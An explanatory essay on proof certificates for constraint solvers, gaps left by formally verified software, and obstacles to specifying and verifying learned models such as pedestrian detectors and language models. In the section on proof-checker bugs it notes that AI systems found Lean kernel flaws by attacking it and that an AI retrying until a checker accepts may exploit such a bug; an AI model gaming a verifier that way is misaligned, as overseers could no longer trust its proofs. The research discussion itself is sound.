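Writing certificates added almost no time to Pumpkin's runs. During the search, Pumpkin records only the conclusion it derives from each dead end. A second program later removes the conclusions that are unnecessary for the proof and fills in the missing steps. Of the 161 problems from the 2025 MiniZinc Challenge, Pumpkin had settled 27 within 20 minutes, including 22 optimization problems. It produced certificates for all 27, and the checker accepted every one. Checking took clearly less time than producing the certificate in 19 cases, about as long in seven and ten times as long in one.

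### Certificates made of 0–1 inequalities

A more general format, VeriPB, expresses all reasoning as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. *An Auditable Constraint Programming Solver*, by Gocht, McCreesh and Nordström, describes a solver that writes VeriPB certificates for constraint problems. The solver first has to translate the problem into this form. For example, one nurse's shift on one day could become four variables, for early, late, night and off, exactly one of which equals 1.

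Vandesande and colleagues list VeriPB's basic rules. Among other things, a certificate may add inequalities together, or divide one by a whole number and round up. Suppose that of three nurses a, b and c, at least one of every pair must be on duty:

a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≥ 1.5. Since the left side is a whole number, it must be at least 2, so at least two of the three nurses are on duty. Such rules work well for counting arguments, including the one that solves the pigeonhole problem.

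VeriPB and DRCP require trust and effort in different places. A user of the solver by Gocht and colleagues has to trust its translation into 0–1 inequalities, whereas FznDrcpCheck reads the constraints directly. But a VeriPB checker needs no change when a developer adds a new propagator, because the propagator's code has to justify each removal using the basic rules. For FznDrcpCheck, someone has to write a new rule and prove it sound. VeriPB also works with many kinds of solver, while DRCP works only for constraint programming.

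One DRCP step may correspond to many VeriPB steps. Flippo and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, checking with VeriPB often took about ten times as long as solving. They developed DRCP, so their comparison is not neutral. VeriPB's tools are also improving. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (2025) presents an efficient set of tools with formally verified checking, and describes earlier work as mostly proof of concept. Vandesande and colleagues added VeriPB certificates to a leading solver for MaxSAT, a kind of optimization over true-or-false variables. Writing the certificates usually slowed the solver only a little, but the researchers still describe checking them as a challenge.

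### Checking against the original problem

A valid certificate is useless if it concerns the wrong problem. FznDrcpCheck checks certificates against FlatZinc, the low-level form that MiniZinc's compiler produces from the user's model. If the compiler translates a constraint wrongly, the checker may accept a valid proof about a different problem from the one the user modelled. This is a practical concern, since Vanroose and colleagues found errors in CPMpy's translation steps.

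Manrique and Szeider (2026), in *LeanCSP*, extend the proof to cover the translation. The user states the problem in Lean, another proof assistant, using a library of more than 40 kinds of constraint. For each kind, they proved in Lean that every solution of the original constraint gives a solution of its 0–1 translation, so if the translated problem has no solution, neither does the original. An ordinary solver does the search and writes a VeriPB certificate, which a verified checker examines inside Lean. The result is a Lean theorem about the problem as the user stated it.

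Their main example is the Schur number S(k), the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can each be given one of k colours so that no sum a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour. Here a and b may be equal. Suppose there are two colours and 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. The number 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. So S(2) = 4.

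With four colours, the answer is S(4) = 44. The solver Chuffed found a colouring of the numbers 1 to 44, which Lean checked directly. Showing that the numbers 1 to 45 have no such colouring is much harder, because there are 4^45 candidates, or about 10^27. For this part, the solver RoundingSat produced a certificate of about 98 megabytes, and the whole check in Lean took 68 seconds.

RoundingSat needed an extra constraint to manage this. Swapping two colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so the solver can consider only colourings in which the four colours first appear in a fixed order. RoundingSat took 43 seconds with this constraint and had not finished after ten minutes without it. A badly chosen constraint can rule out every solution, so LeanCSP requires a proof that the problem with the added constraint is solvable whenever the original is. Manrique and Szeider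 proved this once for their constraint, for any number of interchangeable values, and reused the proof for five families of problems.

The trusted base consists of the problem statement, the small core of Lean that checks all its proofs, and Lean's compiler, because the certificate checker runs as compiled code. It doesn't include the solver or the files that pass between the programs. Manrique and Szeider have so far tested LeanCSP on mathematical problems such as Schur numbers, graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard, but have not reported results for industrial problems as large as the ones in Flippo and colleagues' test.

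### Solvers that give no certificate

Certificates are routine for SAT solvers, which work with true-or-false variables and simple logical constraints. Vandesande and colleagues note that the main tracks of the annual SAT competition have required certificates for several years. *CaDiCaL 3.0* (2026) compares six solvers or solver versions, all of which can write certificates.

Other fields have made less progress. In their review of earlier work, Flippo and colleagues mention Z3 and cvc5, two solvers for logical formulas that include arithmetic. Both can write proofs, but researchers have not agreed on a format for them. A modified version of SCIP can also write proofs, but it lacks many of the standard version's features.

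The review mentions no certificates from Gurobi, CPLEX, CP Optimizer, Gecode or Google's OR-Tools CP-SAT, which are among the most widely used solvers. All five ran in the 2026 MiniZinc Challenge, where CP-SAT won gold in four of the five categories (MiniZinc, 2026). Pumpkin, which can write certificates, took a silver and a bronze, so a solver with this ability can also be competitive. But if a hospital uses one of the other five and it reports that no valid rota exists, the ward manager will usually have no certificate to check. She can run a second solver to see whether it agrees, or look for a short counting argument herself.

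## What can a correctness proof leave out?

A solver can certify every answer and still give a hospital ward a rota that no manager would use, because the certificate covers only the rules as written and the staff list as entered. The certificate also depends on software that nobody has proved correct. For some questions about programs, no general method of proof exists.

### A rota that keeps every rule

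Suppose nobody has booked leave and the solver outputs this rota. Nurses 1 to 3 work only nights, nurses 4 to 7 only early shifts and nurses 8 to 11 only late shifts. Each of these nurses repeats a cycle of five days on and one day off, and no two nurses in the same group are off on the same day. Nurse 12 is off for all 28 days.

At most one nurse in each group is off on any day, so at least two nurses work the night shift, three the early shift and three the late shift. Nobody works more than five days in a row or goes from a night shift to an early shift. The rota therefore satisfies all 684 constraints. But one night nurse, who is off on days 6, 12, 18 and 24, works 24 nights in four weeks, and nurse 12 works no shifts.

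A manager would spot that immediately, but other gaps are harder to see. The ward's rules forbid an early shift on the day after a night shift, but they allow a late one. If night shifts end at 8 a.m. and late shifts start at 2 p.m., a nurse may have six hours to get home, sleep and come back.

Real rotas have the same problem. The BMA, the British doctors' union, says in *Managing rotas and duty rosters for resident doctors in England*, updated in 2024, that a rota may be "strictly compliant with the rules" and still poorly designed. For example, it may switch people between shifts too often or leave no slack for sickness. In 2010, Personnel Today reported that many junior doctors were said to work a week of nights, have a day or two off, and then work a week of late shifts. This pattern complied with European working-time law, but a BMA committee warned that irregular patterns like it could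 threaten patient safety.

The manager can write a rule against each of these once she has thought of it, but she can't use a proof about the existing rules to find the missing ones.

### An added constraint that makes a false answer provable

A specification can also start out right and go wrong when somebody changes it to make the solver faster. Manrique and Szeider, who built LeanCSP to prove such changes safe, give an example based on the Schur problem, where no sum a + b = c may have all three numbers in one colour. With three colours, the numbers 1 to n can be coloured this way up to n = 13. One solution, with R for red, B for blue and G for green, is

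R B B R G G G G G R B B R.

In a related puzzle, the van der Waerden problem, the colouring must avoid evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. Reversing a valid colouring gives another valid one, because reversal keeps the spacing. A modeller might try to save the solver work by keeping only one of each mirror-image pair, requiring the colouring to come strictly before its own reversal in dictionary order.

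Suppose she adds this constraint to the Schur problem too. The problem remains solvable for every n from 2 to 12, as it should. At n = 12, 45 colourings satisfy the new constraint. One is the first twelve letters of the solution above, which comes before its reversal if we rank red before blue, because it starts with R and its reversal starts with B. But at n = 13, the solver reports that no colouring exists. Every valid colouring of 13 numbers reads the same in both directions, so none comes strictly before its reversal, and the constraint rejects them all.

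Tests on small cases miss this because they check only whether a solution exists. The constraint removes valid colourings at smaller sizes, such as R B B R at n = 4, but others remain, so the answer is still "yes". The case n = 1 does fail, since a single colour is its own reversal, but few people would think to test it. The false "no" at 13 is also easy to believe, because the true answer changes to "no" at 14.

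Certifying the final answer doesn't help either. The certificate proves that the problem with the added constraint has no solution at n = 13, which is true, so a correct checker accepts it. The mistake is to conclude that the original problem has no solution.

LeanCSP catches the error by requiring a proof of two statements before it accepts the constraint. Reversing a solution must always give a solution, and every solution must have a version, reversed or not, that satisfies the constraint. The first statement is false at n = 3. R B B is valid, but its reversal, B B R, gives 1 and 2 the same colour although 1 + 1 = 2. At n = 13 the first statement holds because every solution is its own reversal, but the second fails.

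Manrique and Szeider point out that a certificate would fail at each affected size if it also had to justify adding the constraint. A tester who knew one colouring of 13 numbers could also catch the error by checking whether the new constraint allows that colouring. The danger is the common practice of adding such a constraint by hand and certifying only what the solver does afterwards.

### Bugs around the proved code

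Proofs about larger programs depend on assumptions about everything those programs use. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months of searching, the team found 16 bugs, none of them in the notoriously difficult protocols the servers use to coordinate.

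Eleven bugs involved the thin layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old. Verdi's layer deleted its saved copy of the data before the replacement was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Code generated from a proved function also crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the function ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

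Three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool misread the output when the underlying prover crashed, and reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something plainly false. The prover in the IronFleet package did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

The remaining two were errors in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out a repeated request only once. The server did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this behavior, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

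In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. They fed randomly generated C programs to eleven compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. One of the eleven was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning.

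CompCert had six bugs that silently produced wrong programs in its unproved front end, which reads the C code. One made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the processor. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the number was too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. The model left out this limit, so the proof did not rule out the error. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction.

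After about six years of processor time, the team had found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which rearranges code to make it faster, though it had found bugs in that part of every other compiler it tested.

A security advisory listed by GitLab describes a recent fault in libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. The fault corrupted the library's SHA-3 digests (short fingerprints of data), leading to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. It was in fallback code for processors that lack certain instructions. Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who introduced the fault, explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the modern machines used for testing never ran that code.

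*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in software from the messaging service Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. One was a wrong constant in the specification of a method for agreeing on secret keys, so a program could meet that specification and still compute the wrong function.

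Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company replied with a post titled *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs. The disagreement is partly about whether a wrong specification counts as a bug in the code verified against it, a distinction that hardly matters to a user of the library.

### Bugs in the proof checker

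Errors in the proof assistant itself are a practical risk, as bugs found in Lean in 2026 showed. In July, Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel, the small core that checks every proof. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any statement, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says the bug was discovered through an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which Ramana Kumar had produced with help from AI. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more errors of this kind, which AI systems had found by attacking the kernel.

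The security firm Trail of Bits found a different fault and described it in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, much faster, by running compiled code. For one operation, which extracts part of a text, the two methods gave different results when the starting position was extremely large. The definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. Using both results, one can prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. This contradiction makes it possible to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

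LeanCSP relies on Lean's compiler, and its published results used an affected version. Nothing suggests that its certificates involved the faulty operation. Lean lists the compiler among the assumptions of any theorem proved with compiled code, so a careful reader can see the dependence.

These checker bugs are unlikely to affect good-faith checks of an ordinary solver's certificate, since only a very odd proof would exploit them. They matter more when an AI system makes thousands of attempts until the checker accepts one, because the system may find a bug before it finds a valid proof.

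### False facts

A solver treats its input as true, so it gives no warning about a false entry that contradicts nothing else. If the staff list still includes a nurse who has resigned, the resulting rota will be useless. Contradictory entries are less dangerous. If one entry gives a nurse leave on day 10 and another assigns her to the late shift that day, the solver will report that no rota exists, and somebody will investigate.

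A proof has to assume some facts about the world. *Igloo* (2020) presents a method for verifying distributed systems and applies it to servers arranged in a ring. Each server starts with the network address of the next one, and the proof assumes this address is correct. If an operator enters the wrong address, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the system.

A program can also rely on a false assumption about its environment. When a Verdi server restarted, it tried to open the file with its saved data. If this failed for any reason, even a temporary shortage of memory, the server proceeded as if the file did not exist. It could then answer requests without using the data saved before the restart.

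The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes tests of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. They had proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. The tester created a 156-byte archive whose header falsely gave the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes. An unproved part of lean-zip passed this number to Lean's runtime, which added 24 bytes for bookkeeping. The total was too large for a 64-bit number and wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed a far larger read into them. A standard unzip program avoids this problem by comparing the size in the header with the actual size of the file.

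Hospital alert systems use written rules to warn doctors about risky prescriptions. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which alerts appeared wrongly or failed to appear. A common cause was that a rule's list of routes (the ways a patient takes a drug) included some that do not carry the drug through the whole body. Such a rule might treat a skin cream like a tablet. One could call the list a false fact or a badly written part of the rule. Either way, a proof that the software applies the rule correctly would miss the error.

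The car's braking system has the same weakness because its input comes from the neural network. Engineers may prove that the brake responds to every box the network draws, but that proof doesn't guarantee that the car will brake for a pedestrian the network missed.

### Questions that no program can settle

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits automatic verification. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

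No verifier can decide, for every program, whether it gives a correct rota for every permitted staff list. Suppose one could. For any program M and input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then runs a rota program already known to be correct. The new program is correct if M stops on w, but never outputs a rota if M runs for ever. The verifier could therefore decide whether any program stops on a given input, which Turing proved impossible.

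Rice's theorem means that an automatic verifier for all programs must sometimes give a wrong answer, stop without an answer or run for ever. People can still prove a particular program correct. In practice, they help the verifier by supplying invariants, or they restrict the problem, as constraint programming does with finite domains. The theorem applies to an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many states, but far too many to examine one by one.

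Other questions are decidable but take a lot of computing time and storage, and the amount can depend on how somebody states the problem. Manrique and Szeider used a solver to show that 15 points, each joined to all the others, cannot be coloured with 14 colours if joined points must differ. The certificate took up 391 megabytes. After they added a constraint to remove equivalent colourings, it took up 10 kilobytes, and the time to check it fell from 183 seconds to 5 milliseconds. They had proved this constraint safe, but reductions this large also tempt people to add constraints they haven't proved safe, like the faulty one in the Schur problem.

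Proofs also take a lot of human work. HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped build, has 245,000 lines of verified source code, from which a compiler generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Teams therefore leave some properties unproved. Cryspen's programmers try to keep libcrux's running time from revealing anything about secret keys, but a compiler can undo their precautions, and Bhargavan says they do not prove that the compiled program is free of such leaks. Verdi's and Chapar's developers did not set out to prove that their servers would keep responding, and nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting layers made a server crash or hang.

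### Does a proof narrow down where errors can be?

Bhargavan responds that, despite such cases, verification leaves reviewers with much less code to worry about. HACL* has had several bugs in nine years of use. Two were in specifications, but users more often found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code. Fonseca and colleagues explain that proved code is so reliable because a failure requires more than the single mistake that can cause one in ordinary software. A proved component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or verifier hides it.

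Their own comparison supports this only weakly. In a year of bug reports, they found 12 protocol bugs in four unverified distributed systems and none in the three verified ones. But the team acknowledges that the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. The compiler tests are better evidence, because Yang and colleagues tested every compiler with the same kind of random programs and found bugs in the middle part of every one except CompCert. In 105 million test runs of lean-zip, the tester likewise found no memory errors in the verified code.

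*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports far fewer bugs in CompCert than in ordinary compilers, but warns that the unproved part may "not be as small as we may naively expect". Most of the bugs were in the last step, which writes out the assembly instructions. Users also need to know where the proved part ends, and Kobeissi's main complaint about libcrux is that its developers did not make this clear. Even a small unproved part can do great damage. The fault in IronFleet's build tool was a few lines long, but it could make the verification of any program worthless.

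Narrowing down where bugs can be is most useful when someone then tests what is left. Fonseca and colleagues' tests of the boundary between proved and unproved code detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They also tested specifications with a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the specification does not require whatever the disabled piece did. The tool rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function it altered.

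The ward manager can run a similar test by having her solver find the rota that gives a single nurse the most night shifts while keeping every rule. It will find one with 24, so she will know to add a rule limiting each nurse's night shifts.

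## Why is a learned model hard to specify and prove correct?

Engineers who find that their pedestrian detector misses people in wheelchairs can't fix it by writing another rule, the way the ward manager can when she finds a gap in hers. The detector has no list of rules, and nobody knows how to write "this is a person in a wheelchair" as a condition on pixels.

The missing specification is only one of several obstacles to proving a learned model correct. It helps to consider them separately, because some disappear when the model is small or the task is exact. People often group them together by calling neural networks "black boxes" or "stochastic".

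### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

In his lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) asks what it would mean for a program that classifies pictures of animals to be correct. Presumably it should label every dog as a dog and every cat as a cat. A proof would need a mathematical condition that holds for exactly the pixel arrays that show a dog. Bollig thinks this condition would be extremely hard to write, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need a neural network, since the condition itself could be used to identify dogs.

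His argument applies to recognition but not to every task. The ward's rules would be a complete specification for a network trained to propose rotas, and the network could still be useful, because finding a rota that follows the rules is harder than checking one.

Definitions in words do not help much in specifying which images show a pedestrian. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot". That leaves out people in wheelchairs, so an engineer might write "person" instead. But the dictionary defines "person" using "human", and looking up further words never leads to a definition in terms of pixels.

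Engineers still have to write requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes an emergency brake that combines radar with a learned pedestrian recogniser. The recogniser must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. The time limit is exact, and the engineers checked it against braking distances at different speeds, but "pedestrian" and "valid" are much less precise.

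Sometimes a stricter requirement is easier to specify. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but "detect obstacles within 10 meters" can be specified precisely, and a conventional program with suitable sensors can meet that requirement. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles avoids pedestrians without recognising them. The stricter requirement isn't enough when the car has to treat people differently from other obstacles, for example when it can't avoid hitting one of two things in its path.

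Engineers still have not solved this problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists the "specification bottleneck" first among its challenges. Language models have the same problem. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so evaluators always have to choose a test oracle, such as a program that decides whether a response is harmful. Any guarantee about the model then depends on that choice.

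The usual substitute for a specification is a set of labelled examples. The *White Paper* argues that the data set must count as part of the specification, because for some tasks it is the only statement of what people want. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* calls a training set an inadequate substitute, because a specification can cover infinitely many inputs, while a training set covers only the inputs it contains. Both points seem right, since the examples may be the best available statement of what people want and still leave the correct output unspecified for almost every possible input.

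The labels also contain errors. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four widely used data sets. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, they found 63,348 objects, compared with 39,597 in the original labels. In Cityscapes, another street collection, they found only 5 percent more. Many of the new objects were small or partly hidden, or lay in regions that the original labels marked as "don't care". When the team counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the annotators largely agreed, the number of missing boxes in KITTI fell from 22,710 to 961. Experts who reviewed a sample of the KITTI images estimated that even the new labels miss about 12 percent of visible objects.

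*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that, in 1,497 KITTI images with 896 labelled pedestrians, 228 people had no box and 156 had an inaccurate one. The errors ranged from 4 to 76 percent of the original number of labels, depending on how large a person had to appear to be counted and how sure the annotators were. If a detector draws a correct box around one of the unlabelled people, a test that uses the original labels counts it as a mistake.

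### Three meanings of "stochastic"

The *White Paper* describes all machine-learning models as "stochastic by nature", and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, refers to their "stochastic origin". Randomness does not necessarily rule out proof. It can be in the training, the outputs or the inputs, and each has different consequences for proof.

Training usually starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the same training run on different platforms gave accuracies that differed by 2.9 percent. A proof about one trained network therefore doesn't cover the next one, even if it is trained the same way. But once training ends, the parameters are fixed. Unless the network chooses its outputs at random, the same image always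 gives the same boxes. As Bollig points out, such a network follows precise instructions, much as a program does, so it is in principle possible to prove properties of it.

Rounding complicates this slightly. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 10^20, −10^20 and 1 gives 1 if the computer adds the two large numbers first, but 0 if it adds −10^20 and 1 first, because that sum rounds back to −10^20. Processors that do many additions at once may vary the order, so the same network can give slightly different results for the same input. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify how a network behaves in this arithmetic without knowing the order of all its operations.

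Outputs are random in most uses of language models. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues define the verification problem for a given prompt as finding

P = the sum of the probabilities of all complete responses that satisfy the property.

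"The model never gives a harmful response" is too strong a requirement for a language model. The usual formula for token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every response has some chance of appearing. A useful specification sets a limit, such as one harmful response in a million.

A verifier can still prove such a limit. Suppose it has examined some of the possible responses to a prompt, and those that satisfy the property have a total probability of 70 percent, while those that violate it total 5 percent. P must then lie between 70 and 95 percent, whatever the remaining responses contain. BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, calculates bounds this way, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes a related method that gives guaranteed lower bounds.

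Nobody knows in advance which images a car's camera will record, so engineers treat the model's inputs as random and describe them with a probability distribution over images. An error rate is only meaningful relative to such a distribution, but a proof that covers every permitted input doesn't need one.

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, treats hardware failures as either random or systematic, but software failures only as systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and a design change can remove them. The *White Paper* argues that learned models have both kinds of error, so current software standards don't fit them. But a fixed network that misses a pedestrian in one image will miss her every time it receives that image, so the only random part is whether the car ever encounters that situation.

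### Training lowers the average error

A programmer who writes a rota solver tries to make it correct for every staff list. Training has a weaker goal, which is to adjust the parameters to lower the average error on the training examples. Engineers hope the average error on new inputs will also be low.

Learning theory says when this hope is justified. Count each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. Let R̂(f) be the average error of model f on n training examples, and R(f) its average error over the whole distribution of inputs. Engineers can measure R̂(f), but not R(f). Suppose the examples are independent draws from that distribution, and training chooses among N possible models. For any one model picked in advance, the chance that R(f) exceeds R̂(f) by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The chance that this happens for at least one of the N models is at most N times as large. Setting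 that product equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives a simple PAC bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N models satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a model with 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each, N = 2^8000. With a million training examples and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.053. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of its training examples, then with at least 99 percent probability over the random draw of those examples, it will be wrong on at most 6.3 percent of new inputs. For a model with a million such parameters, the square root is about 1.7, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Theorists have developed tighter bounds, but they have the same general form.

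Even a very tight bound doesn't guarantee that the model is right on any single input. If R(f) is at most 6.3 percent, the model may be wrong on any set of inputs whose total probability is no more than that. One particular street image is far less probable, so the bound allows a mistake on it. The bound can also allow mistakes on a whole group of inputs. If one image in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, a detector that misses every one of them can still be right 99.99 percent of the time. Dangerous situations are often rare in the training data, so a model can have a low average error and still make the mistakes that matter most.

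Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, describe a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90 percent on algebra tests, but this doesn't tell him whether 42 is right. They propose training models to prove each answer to a verifier, a program written by people that rejects a wrong answer with high probability on every input. The model may still fail to prove some answers, but Bob can rely on those that the verifier accepts. Like the certificates that constraint solvers produce, these proofs require somebody to define a right answer, which is possible in algebra but not in recognizing pedestrians.

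### The parameters have no separate duties

Programmers usually prove a large program correct part by part. In a constraint solver, for example, a developer who replaces one propagator only has to prove the new one correct. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that neural networks do not allow this kind of modular analysis, unlike automata, which are simple mathematical machines that move between states.

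Two tiny networks in Bollig's notes show the difficulty. Both use the function ReLU, which replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. One network computes

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

The last two terms together always equal y. The first term adds x − y if x is larger and nothing otherwise, so the result is the larger of x and y. Each part has a clear role, and the proof takes two sentences. The other network has the same structure but less tidy numbers:

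0.24 × ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84 × ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y) + 0.97 × ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y) + 0.07.

For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it gives 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. Each output is close to the larger input, so anyone who tested it only on positive numbers would probably conclude that it approximates the larger number. But none of its terms can be negative, so its output is never below 0.07. For x = −3 and y = −5, it gives about 2.07, although the larger number is −3.

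A reader can find this fault by hand because the formula has only ten numbers, but a real network may have billions. *Verification of neural networks*, a page from the French research institute CEA-List, describes networks as series of very large algebraic calculations "with no obvious link to the result produced".

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* estimates how much this matters compared with the missing specification. It counts how many of the methods recommended in ISO 26262 would still be usable, giving more weight to the more strongly recommended ones.

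| Situation | Usable verification methods | Usable testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

Here "verification" means methods such as inspection and formal proof, which examine software without running it. Opaque parameters rule out most of these methods but hardly affect testing. A missing specification rules out about half of the methods of each kind, because a tester also needs to know the right output.

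Neither problem affects every learned model. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes small learned components attached to language models. The components use a list of statements to answer yes-or-no questions about two people in a family, a task with an exact definition. Training succeeded in 23 runs, and the researchers proved that all 23 components answer every such question correctly, however long the list. They checked nine of these proofs in Lean.

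Five other runs failed, and the proof method rejected all five. One of the failed components answered all 3,000 random tests correctly when the researchers let it run until its output settled. But the language model reads the answer after a limited number of steps, and at that point the component was still wrong on chains of four or more statements. The proofs take a component's input as given, and the researchers can only measure how accurately the language model turns the text into that input.

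### Too many inputs to try

Even if nobody can prove a model correct from its parameters, a very small model can still be tested on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this for a model with 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, which amounts to a proof by cases.

Even ordinary inputs are far too numerous to check one by one. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, just large enough to show a handwritten digit, has 784 pixels with 256 possible levels each, so there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. There are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

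Nearly all those images are noise that no camera would record, so it would be enough to check the realistic ones. But Cordeiro and colleagues point out that usually nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. Without one, engineers can't list the realistic images or prove a property for them alone. Instead, they most commonly check small regions around the training examples.

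Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't remove the problem. Agarwal and colleagues state that any sound verifier that treats the model as a black box, seeing only its outputs, may need a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. Suppose a verifier tries all but one input, gets right answers and declares the model correct. It would also declare correct a second model that gives the same answers on those inputs but a wrong one on the input left out, because it sees the same outputs from both. The verifier is therefore not sound. Choosing inputs at random helps little, since a verifier that tries half of them will find a single wrong answer only half the time.

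This limit applies to testers who want certainty, and they need far fewer trials if they only want to estimate how often a model fails. It also doesn't apply to a verifier that can read the model's parameters. Some programs use the parameters to analyse networks, much as a constraint solver rules out rotas without trying them, although verification is NP-complete even for simple networks. People who can use a company's model but not inspect its parameters can't run this analysis.

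### A right answer does not extend to neighbouring inputs

Engineers who test physical structures can often infer what would happen between the loads they tested. If a beam holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will also hold 15. But a network that recognises a pedestrian in one image may not recognise her in another image that looks the same.

Szegedy and colleagues showed that this hope is mistaken. Even the most accurate networks changed their answers when the researchers altered an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. The main partial remedy is to add altered images to the training data, but Cordeiro and colleagues still considered the problem unresolved in 2025.

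Many tiny changes to an input can add up to change a model's output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 784 pixel levels by either +1 or −1, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. One image scores 1,000, well above zero. If every pixel then changes by two levels out of 255, up where the multiplier is −1 and down where it is +1, each change lowers the total by 2. Together they lower it by 1,568, to −568, and the output becomes "no", although the image looks the same.

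Random tests would almost certainly miss this. If a tester moves each pixel up or down by two levels at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 56. The tester also cannot try every possibility, because about 10^548 images lie within two levels of the original at every pixel. Real networks are more complicated than this classifier, but they also add up many small contributions.

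Local robustness rules out such changes. A network f is robust around an input a if, for every input x within distance ε of a, the output f(x) lies within distance δ of f(a). Cordeiro and colleagues note that a network cannot learn this property from data alone, because it concerns inputs that are not in the data set.

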